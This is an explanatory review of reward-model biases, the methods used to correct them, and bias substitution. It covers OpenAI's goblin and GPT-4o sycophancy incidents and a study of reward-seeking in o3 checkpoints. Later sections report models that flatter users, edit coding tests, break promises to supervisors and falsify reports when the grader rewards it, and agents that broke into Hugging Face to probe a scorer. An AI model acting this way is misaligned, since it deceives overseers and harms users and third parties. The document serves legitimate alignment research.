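Deleting part of a network, as Xu and colleagues did with their value neurons, tests whether anything downstream depends on it. Removing a bias from a reward model is the same kind of test, although developers usually do it to improve the model. If the bias disappears and nothing else changes, the reward model scored that feature separately from the rest. If something useful disappears too, or another bias grows, the features were connected, either inside the reward model or in the text that policies write.

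### Subtracting a direction

Fein and colleagues used a method called null-space projection to try to remove four of the biases they had measured: length, hedging, position and agreement with the user. For length, they took the average final hidden state for verbose correct solutions minus the average for concise ones, scaled to length 1, as the direction p. They then subtracted whatever part of each hidden state h lay along it:

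h_null = h − α Σₖ (pₖ·h) pₖ.

Some biases need several directions, such as one for each position in a list of options. These directions are first made perpendicular, and the sum then covers all of them. With α = 1, the subtraction is complete.

When the score is linear in h, with weights v, a complete subtraction of one direction gives

v·h_null = (v − (v·p)p)·h.

The projection therefore produces the same scores as a new set of scoring weights would, and those scores no longer depend on the removed direction. The projection doesn't change the network's representation, so a probe on the original activations would still detect length.

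| Reward model | Accuracy with a verbose correct answer, before → after | Points of accuracy lost to hedging, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |

Removing the length direction corrected most of the four newer models' bias against verbose answers and changed their accuracy on concise solutions by less than a point. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about chance on both concise and verbose solutions, because it had relied on length alone to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

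Before the projection, a nearly uniform penalty on hedging masked a weaker preference that depended on whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version about 99% of the time, whether or not its ranking was correct. After the projection, it did so in 65% of cases when its ranking was correct and in 34% when its ranking was wrong.

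The projection was less effective at removing position bias. Moving the correct option from one end of the list to the other changed DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics by 37 points before the projection and by 9 points after it. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same gap shrank only from 24 points to 19.

None of these projections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more than 0.8 points. When the reward models chose the best of 64 mathematics solutions, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

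However, an edit can change the scale of a model's scores with little effect on its accuracy. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2 but hardly changed the order of the responses. Under a KL penalty, smaller scores act like a larger β, so a policy trained on the edited reward would change less in every respect. If it also hedged more than a policy trained on the original reward, some of the difference might be due to weaker optimisation.

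### What a single direction could not separate

To remove agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues took the direction that separates responses that accept a user's suggested answer from responses that give a different one. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, removing this direction cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But among questions the model had got wrong by itself, the share that a correct suggestion put right also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost nearly all the benefit of correct suggestions, which fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, and agreed with wrong ones more often than before.

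Most of these models agreed less after the projection, so the direction did affect agreement. But harmful and helpful agreement shared that direction. Fein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations to distinguish the two, with AUCs ranging from 0.49 to 0.77. Whether agreement is harmful depends on whether the user is right, but the projection subtracts the same direction in either case.

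Removing one feature can weaken a useful one even if the useful one has its own direction. Suppose agreement points along p and correctness along q, where p and q are unit vectors with p·q = 0.5, and the scoring weights are p + q. One unit of either feature then adds 1.5 to the score. Projecting out p reduces the contribution of agreement to zero and that of correctness to 0.75. If the directions were perpendicular, correctness would lose nothing.

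Fein and colleagues sort the biases into a low-complexity group (length, hedging and position) and a high-complexity group (user agreement and model style). They intend the grouping to describe what a linear correction can fix. As further evidence, they trained a classifier to detect each bias, deleted the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. AUC fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length, and from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for model style.

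Style thus behaved rather like length in this test, though the pattern was weaker. In four of the five models, deleting one direction made style almost undetectable. Fein and colleagues do not report trying to project style out of the reward itself. Their claim that style resists linear correction is plausible, because a model's style is closely tied to its content, but it has much less evidence behind it than the claim about user agreement.

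Even when projection succeeds, the network may not keep length in a single direction. The classifier still reached 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B after the first deletion, although the projection had helped that model. The direction also depends on the examples used to define it. On RewardBench 2, removing the direction found in mathematics solutions lowered DeBERTa's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. AllenAI-Llama-8B had penalised verbose mathematics, and without this penalty, the other factors that raised its scores for long responses showed more clearly. Fein and colleagues fitted a new direction when they moved to open-ended prompts.

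Removing only part of a feature sometimes works best. In another experiment, they attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation was 0.27 at first, 0.33 with half of the confidence directions removed, and 0.10 with all of them removed. Those directions evidently encoded both a general preference for confidence and some information about which answers were correct.

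### Reweighting the pairs

A projection edits the model after training. The alternative is to change the training data so that the model learns different features. Wang and colleagues keep every preference pair but change the weight of each one, using a quantity called susceptibility.

They begin with a trained reward model and sample many slightly different settings of its weights, favouring those that fit the training data well. For each setting they record its loss on every training pair and on the easy, normal and hard splits of RM-Bench. If the settings that do well on a particular pair also tend to do well on the hard split, then giving that pair more weight should lower the hard loss. Formally, the susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to a training pair with loss ℓ is

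χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where L is the average training loss and the covariance runs over the sampled settings. A positive χ means that more weight on the pair would raise φ.

This gives a table with a row for each benchmark split and a column for each training pair. The researchers want better performance on the hard split and worse performance on the easy one, so they invert the table to find the training-pair weights that should produce this change. The calculation is accurate only for small changes, so they retrain the model on the reweighted data to check the actual effect. They call this procedure patterning.

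| Change in accuracy (points) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning with 3 target losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Patterning with 15 target losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | – |

With three targets, patterning raised accuracy on the hard split from 42.4% to 56.6%. The change in overall accuracy was no larger than its standard error of 0.4 points. Accuracy on the easy split fell, but some fall is expected when a model relies less on style. If the model had ignored style completely and kept its original 70.6% accuracy on the normal split, it would have lost 17 points on the easy split and gained 28 on the hard split. Patterning produced most of that loss and half of that gain.

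In the rough model from the behavioural tests, a lead m on substance competes with a style bonus s. Retraining cut the style bonus from about 0.67 to 0.23, while the lead on substance, read from the normal split, went from 0.54 to 0.50. Retraining therefore reduced the preference for style without improving the ability to judge content.

The three-target version also sharply reduced accuracy on one category of RM-Bench, prompts that touch on safety but should be answered. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation. They responded with a version that had fifteen targets, one for each split in each of five subjects. It gave up some of the gain on the hard split and improved overall accuracy, but it lost more on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is the more independent test because the weights were calculated from losses on RM-Bench.

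Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also reduced bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked for a Llama model. This suggests the weights capture something about the data as well as features specific to one network.

SteerRM, by Sun and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar result without retraining, by using sparse-autoencoder features in a finished reward model. The table gives the figures Wang and colleagues quote for its main configuration. These come from a different, Llama-based reward model, so a difference of a point or two between the rows means little. SteerRM's best result on the hard split was a gain of 13.2 points, but that result used features selected with the help of RM-Bench samples. Two unrelated methods, one acting on data and the other on activations, thus had almost the same effect, raising accuracy on the hard split and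 lowering it on the easy one.

### Ties, bonuses and causal assumptions

Moya and colleagues propose tied pairs as a remedy. These pairs discourage weight on any property that differs between the two responses, so nobody has to identify the spurious feature.

A tie only constrains the responses' total scores, though, not the weight on each feature. Suppose the longer response in every tie is also more confident by the same amount. Weights of +0.3 on length and −0.3 on confidence then satisfy all the ties, and so do weights of zero on both, so the ties need to vary the features independently. An annotator also has to judge that the two responses are equally good, and one who likes long answers will mark the wrong pairs as tied.

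Another approach is to account for the feature separately during training, so that the model doesn't learn it. In the length example, where longer responses win 60% of the time, suppose the longer response gets a fixed bonus of 0.41 throughout training. The bonus already predicts the 60%, so the updates to the length weight cancel and it stays at zero. When the bonus is removed after training, the score doesn't depend on length. A bonus of 1 would be too large, and training would compensate with a length weight of about −0.59.

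Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining a concept away, and apply the idea to post-training in four ways. Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations while the model trains. Reward shaping changes the reward for the concept. Inoculation prompting explicitly instructs the model to produce the behaviour during training, so that it need not adopt the behaviour as a habit. Filtering removes the examples that would teach the concept. In their experiments with formatting probes, discouraging one kind of formatting also reduced the others, which shows that suppressing a feature can reduce related features and doesn't always promote another.

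Causal reward models rely on assumptions about how labels arise. Lamparth and colleagues describe one such method, *RRM* (2025), which pairs a prompt's own responses with responses written for other prompts and labels the mismatched responses as losers. A long or heavily formatted response is then about as likely to lose as to win, so length and formatting stop predicting the label. This guarantee depends on the assumed causal diagram and on the rule that mismatched responses always lose. The added pairs mainly teach the model to recognise relevance to the prompt, only one part of quality.

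Methods that split a representation into an intended part and a spurious part depend on a clean split. The image classifier HEX removed a learned representation of texture that also contained some information about the objects themselves, and its accuracy dropped. Ng and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness, since it keeps any bias that all annotators share.

### Bias substitution

Each of these methods can pass its own test and still leave a policy something to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when correcting one bias leads a policy to exploit another, and they try to define when a correction has worked.

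They start from a list of features φ₁ to φ_K and a fixed collection of prompts and responses, which they call the audit distribution. A linear regression on this collection writes the score as

r = Σ gᵢφᵢ + remainder, with g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr],

where Φ is the list of features as a vector, E is the average over the audit distribution, and the remainder is uncorrelated with every listed feature. The coefficient gᵢ is the *linear reliance* of the score on feature i. This is a weaker notion than the reliance that editing a response reveals, since a regression coefficient can also reflect unlisted properties that accompany the feature.

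A single-axis mitigation is any change to the reward that shrinks the magnitude of one coefficient gᵢ. The standard version subtracts gᵢφᵢ from the score. On the audit distribution, this sets the targeted coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it passes any check of that coefficient by construction. The same regression on an optimised policy's responses would generally give different coefficients.

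Lamparth and colleagues therefore judge a mitigation by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward. If true reward is higher in the second policy and the other spurious features have not changed, the mitigation succeeded. If true reward is higher but another spurious feature changed, they call it a contaminated success. If another spurious feature changed and true reward fell or stayed the same, they call it bias substitution. If true reward fell but the other features did not change, they call it overcorrection. If nothing changed, the mitigation was inconsequential.

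This definition counts changes in either direction. If a length penalty also led a policy to drop needless headings, the result would be a contaminated success. That label seems harsh, since both changes are improvements. The size and direction of each change are more useful to know than the label.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

A reward with three features shows how one correction can lead to each of these outcomes. Suppose the true reward is quality, and the learned reward gives positive weights to quality, length and confidence, with a weight of β on length. Suppose also that the features of the starting policy's responses are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. Removing length from the reward then changes the average of every other feature by minus its correlation with length in those responses.

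| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The four rows use the same reward model, correction and audit distribution, and differ only in how the developer's starting policy tends to behave. When that policy's short answers tend to be confident, the old reward for length had been suppressing confidence, so confidence rises once that reward is removed.

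Lamparth and colleagues prove their main theorem with a construction of this kind. Any score computed from the audit distribution, including accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench, is the same in all four cases. This would still hold if the benchmark included the true quality of every audit response. The RM-Bench improvements from patterning and SteerRM therefore can't establish how a policy trained on the corrected rewards would behave.

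The theorem shows that such cases exist but not that they are common, so benchmark scores may still be informative on average. It also assumes that the audit responses come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they came from that policy, one could in principle reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate the effect of optimisation. In practice this works only for light optimisation, because under strong optimisation nearly all the weight falls on a few rare responses.

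### A length penalty in training

To test whether substitution happens in an ordinary training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic. The reward was the Skywork-Llama-8B score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds for each of three values of λ.

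| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

In TriviaQA, the policy answers factual questions in its own words. Its accuracy on MMLU, where it picks answers from a list, did not change, so it probably still had much of its knowledge but used it less well in free answers. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

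It is less clear how the penalty did this. Lamparth and colleagues describe optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, which is plausible because the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores. But hedging also adds tokens. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 the penalty subtracts 0.72 points for it, regardless of how the reward model scores hedging. A policy trained only to be brief might therefore also become more confident, and training one would show how much the learned reward contributed.

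The rise of 0.04 in stated confidence can't explain the loss of accuracy, because it can't turn correct answers into wrong ones. The policy may have stopped recalling relevant facts before it answered. In that case, the penalty removed a useful effect of length, and confidence rose at the same time. The run would still count as harmful substitution under the taxonomy, which records what changed but not which change caused the harm.

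Lamparth and colleagues also found a link between length and flattery. They collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, but in the GRPO runs the rate at which the policy gave way to users did not change significantly. Correlations between features can suggest which feature a policy might shift towards, but they aren't enough to predict it.

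### Published mitigations

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning. With five of them, true reward fell in at least one reported setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the method. The papers on another twelve measured an improvement in an optimised policy's behaviour but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The papers on the remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward.

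None of the 30 had therefore provided enough evidence to establish a clean success by the survey's standard, though many may have worked as intended. More worryingly, none measured confidence in the policy's outputs, even though many targeted length, which is connected to confidence.

One of the re-evaluated methods, by Zeyu Huang and others (2025), estimates how the score depends on length across a whole dataset and subtracts the estimate. When responses to different prompts were pooled, it cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. It did much worse on responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n sampling compares. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's correlation within prompts went from 0.09 to −0.23, so a slight preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. On mathematics, best-of-64 accuracy with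 AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues' own projection worked better, reducing the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the answers chosen by the corrected reward. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, it preferred those chosen by the uncorrected reward, which won about 54% of comparisons.

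### When the replacement is not on the list

Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature in the outputs of both optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome, because these quantities define the possible outcomes. In practice, developers should optimise a policy against the corrected reward, at least by best-of-n or a short training run, and track and report length, confidence and sycophancy together. Because the outcome depends on the starting policy, they should repeat this with at least two starting policies of different origins. They should also report any change in the scale of the reward.

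If true reward falls after the correction, a further test is to vary the correction's strength. If removing half of the length term helps but removing all of it hurts, the correction was too large. If no strength helps, the term probably contained something useful, as the confidence directions did in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

Lamparth and colleagues accept that their method can show at most that no substitution occurred among the measured features. In the three-feature example, if confidence is not measured, the second row looks the same as the first, so a contaminated success passes as a clean one. The third row also looks the same as the fourth, so a developer would see an overcorrection, weaken the length penalty and never learn that the policy had become overconfident.

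Measuring true quality gives some protection against features nobody has named, because it reveals harm even when the cause is unknown. This works for mathematics and trivia. For advice or essays, human or automated judges usually do the measuring, and if they also favour confident answers, a policy that has become overconfident may appear to have improved.

Methods that don't start from a list can narrow the gap. Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the differences between chosen and rejected responses, and the same method could compare the outputs of the two policies. It would have had a good chance of finding the change in confidence, since it found expressing uncertainty as a feature in HH-RLHF. It would probably have missed the fall in accuracy, because text embeddings encode correctness poorly, so developers would need both kinds of measurement.

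Longer lists of features produce more false alarms. If none of 20 independent features has really moved and each test has a 5% error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have moved. Lamparth and colleagues deal with this by ignoring movements below a threshold. The threshold has to reflect how much harm a movement would do, which nobody yet knows for a newly discovered feature.

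## What production models have shown

In late 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors more and more often, a habit nobody had listed as a bias to check for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit from a reward signal to the training data of a later model.

### From a reward for playfulness to goblins

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, so nobody was alarmed.

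Mentions of "goblin" became more common again with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT then offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language, so some of this difference came from the prompt rather than from training.

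OpenAI looked for a cause in training by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference was.

This comparison holds the task fixed, but responses with goblins in them may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same responses again would show how much the reward relied on the word itself. The habit could have grown even if the reward favoured only the playfulness, because reinforcement learning makes all the words of a high-scoring response more probable.

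OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt. The same network produces both kinds of response. If training raised the log-odds of "goblin" equally in every context, the word's frequency would rise by the same factor everywhere, because the word is rare. A second reward that favoured creature words under all prompts could produce the same pattern, but the audit makes that less likely because the Nerdy reward stood out from the other signals.

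The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse model-written responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on examples with a tic tends to reproduce it. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found most uses of "frog" legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

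| Link in the chain | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward strengthened the habit | Higher scores for creature-word responses, and more mentions as training went on | Mentions would have risen less without this reward |
| The habit spread to other prompts | A nearly equal proportional rise without the Nerdy prompt | The rise came from Nerdy training |
| Fine-tuning data carried it on | Many examples in GPT-5.5's data, and more mentions by GPT-5.5 | The examples contributed to the increase |

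OpenAI's fixes don't settle the inferred parts of this explanation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Nerdy had produced two thirds of all mentions, so retiring it would have removed about that share even if the reward had played no part. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it added an instruction against goblins to that model's Codex prompt. Training a later model without the reward but on unfiltered data would separate the effect of removing the reward from the effect of filtering the data.

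### A new reward signal and a sycophantic update

The goblins were mostly harmless, but an update to GPT-4o a year earlier was not. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, and ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

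According to that account, the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticised it as "relatively thin" and later welcomed OpenAI's fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) (Willison, 2025). OpenAI wrote there that it trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape its behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and included changes to memory and fresher data.

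Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, as many trained reward models do.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how changes that pass tests individually can still cause a failure when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering response 0.5 points below a frank one, while the newer signals score it 1 point above. The flattering response gets the higher combined score once the newer signals have more than a third of the total weight. If two changes each move a fifth of the total weight to the newer signals, either change alone leaves the flattering response 0.2 points behind. Together they put it 0.1 points ahead, even though each signal still scores the responses as before.

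OpenAI's tests before launch missed the new model's sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured it. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they share much of the new reward's bias. If users give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them, a policy trained on those ratings should do well in the trial because it is sycophantic.

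The evidence that didn't depend on ratings came from expert testers. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

Restoring the previous version removed the behaviour, so the update as a whole was responsible. But OpenAI reports no training runs that omitted individual changes, and it says only that user feedback likely played a role.

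### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A policy can learn to write about goblins or to flatter people because such responses scored well, without representing the process that scored them. A *reward-seeking* policy does represent that process, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, an automated test or a monitor. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, since a model can have one narrow trick for passing tests without any beliefs about graders, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it believes that good behaviour scores well.

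Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The tendency is hard to measure because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions wherever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

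Models occasionally follow a grader's preference openly, even when it conflicts with the user's request. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But such examples are hand-picked, and models sometimes recognise a grader's preference in the prompt as a test.

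The researchers change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, memos, textbooks and other documents written as if a claim were true. These describe what various authorities prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model has no such behaviour to copy.

Changing a model's belief about what its grader prefers isn't enough to show that the model is following the grader. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and then uses them more often than loops. It may be following the grader, or it may have concluded that users must like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw this second effect, which they call belief transfer, in early experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU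 law, and started using comprehensions.

The contrastive design puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them).

Both copies get the same amount of text about each style, so mentions of comprehensions alone should not add to the gap. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. The researchers repeated this with two other choices of coding style and with two other authorities, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. They mostly report the gap in log-odds, because changes are harder to see in rates near 0% or 100%.

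As a check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the gaps for the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and that version's gaps had moved towards users. The result makes the sign of a single gap less trustworthy than a change in the gap from one version of a model to another.

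They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Both had learned to pass coding tests by editing them. In the gpt-oss-120b version, the average grader gap for comprehensions on short tasks was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the Kimi K2.5 version, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned the models' tricks, which suggests that the training had taught them something about graders beyond those tricks.

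### Results from the o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement-learning run that developed the capabilities of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints had no safety training, and none was the model that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader, and the estimated probability of growth rounded to 1.000 in each. The gap changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, although the estimated probability that it grew was 0.98 for the pairing of users with EU law.

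The growth was clear in short Python tasks, but the evidence for it was weak in a set of realistic programming exercises, where the probabilities ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. In a set that combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

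| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These figures correspond to an odds ratio of about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so most of its gap came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty had no comparable effect. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

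### Rival explanations

Later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in many ways, and some of these differences could widen the gap even if reward-seeking did not increase. Højmark and colleagues tested several of these possibilities.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints reason at greater length | Compare responses of similar length | The gap still grew |
| They recall the documents more often | Keep only responses whose reasoning recalls the preferences correctly | The gap still grew, but few early responses remained |
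| Log-odds exaggerate small changes near 0% or 100% | Use differences in plain percentages | The gap still grew |
| They find claims about graders more believable than claims about other authorities | Have the models rate the documents' realism | Ratings fell slightly for all authorities |
| The idea of a grader is closer to coding than the other authorities are | Use coding tasks built around ethical conflicts | The gap grew in most of them |

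The check on recall matters most because later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often. Højmark and colleagues accept that this explains part of the growth. The filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on the ten sets of tasks with ethical or safety-related conflicts, and such a small group may be unusual in other ways.

The believability check is weak too, since a rating given in conversation may not reflect how deeply fine-tuning instils a claim. The last explanation also hasn't been fully ruled out, because those tasks still measured coding style. The researchers suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even closer to coding, but haven't done so. The honesty results make a pure coding effect less likely, although they come from a single pairing of authorities.

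The design better handles the concern that the documents about graders were simply more persuasive. That would widen the gap at every checkpoint, but the gap would grow across checkpoints only if later ones responded more strongly to the difference in persuasiveness. The main uncertainty is therefore whether the result generalises, since it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents needed many revisions before the method worked reliably.

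### The grader's verdict as a feature

"What the grader rewards" can be a feature that a policy's behaviour depends on, and training strongly favours this. If the grader mistakenly denies reward to the intended behaviour in 5% of training tasks, a policy that follows the developer's intentions is rewarded 95% of the time, while one that correctly predicts the grader is rewarded every time. Whenever the grader and the developer's intentions disagree, training pushes the policy towards what the grader rewards.

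In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to teach agents to look for it, because the reward stayed with the coin. The same remedy doesn't work for a policy that seeks reward, because changing the tasks can't separate the reward from what the policy seeks. Correcting the grader's mistakes would stop training from favouring the policy that follows the grader, but it would also leave no tasks that distinguish the two policies. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument for why reward-seeking may be hard to remove.

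Weaker models, at least, are less likely to learn to predict the grader, because working out what it checks is harder than adding words or flattering someone. In one environment with one grader, a simple habit may earn all the available reward and leave little for a more general strategy to improve. Predicting the grader becomes more useful when training covers many environments with different graders, and easier as models learn more about how developers train them.

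Some evidence suggests that models at another company also represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the model relied on the representation, but it doesn't show what the model would do when the grader and the developer disagree.

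In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff of the evaluation organisation METR and of Redwood Research investigated the attack and concluded that the agents seemed to have carried it out mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

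A model that prefers what the grader rewards may pursue approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and protect some other goal. The contrastive gap doesn't distinguish these motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the team behind the measurements, includes whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align.

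### How far incidents can serve as evidence

Production cases show effects that small experiments miss. A reward meant for one personality apparently changed how a model wrote for everyone, and model-written training data may then have carried the habit into the next model. The experiments described earlier could not have revealed this loop because each covered a single training run. The GPT-4o update also depended on how several reward signals combined, whereas most experiments optimise a policy against one.

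Evidence from production models lacks proper controls. Testing the explanation of the goblins properly would require training the same model again without the Nerdy reward, and companies rarely repeat a production run for that purpose. The reward-seeking study comes closer to a controlled experiment because it compares copies of the same checkpoint that were given opposite beliefs, but it has no second o3 trained without the suspected cause.

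OpenAI is also the main source of evidence about its own models. It chose which comparisons to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the audit of its reward signals. There have been some outside checks. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of a different training mistake. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices and read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Nobody has reported a comparable inspection of the reward signals behind the goblins or the GPT-4o update.

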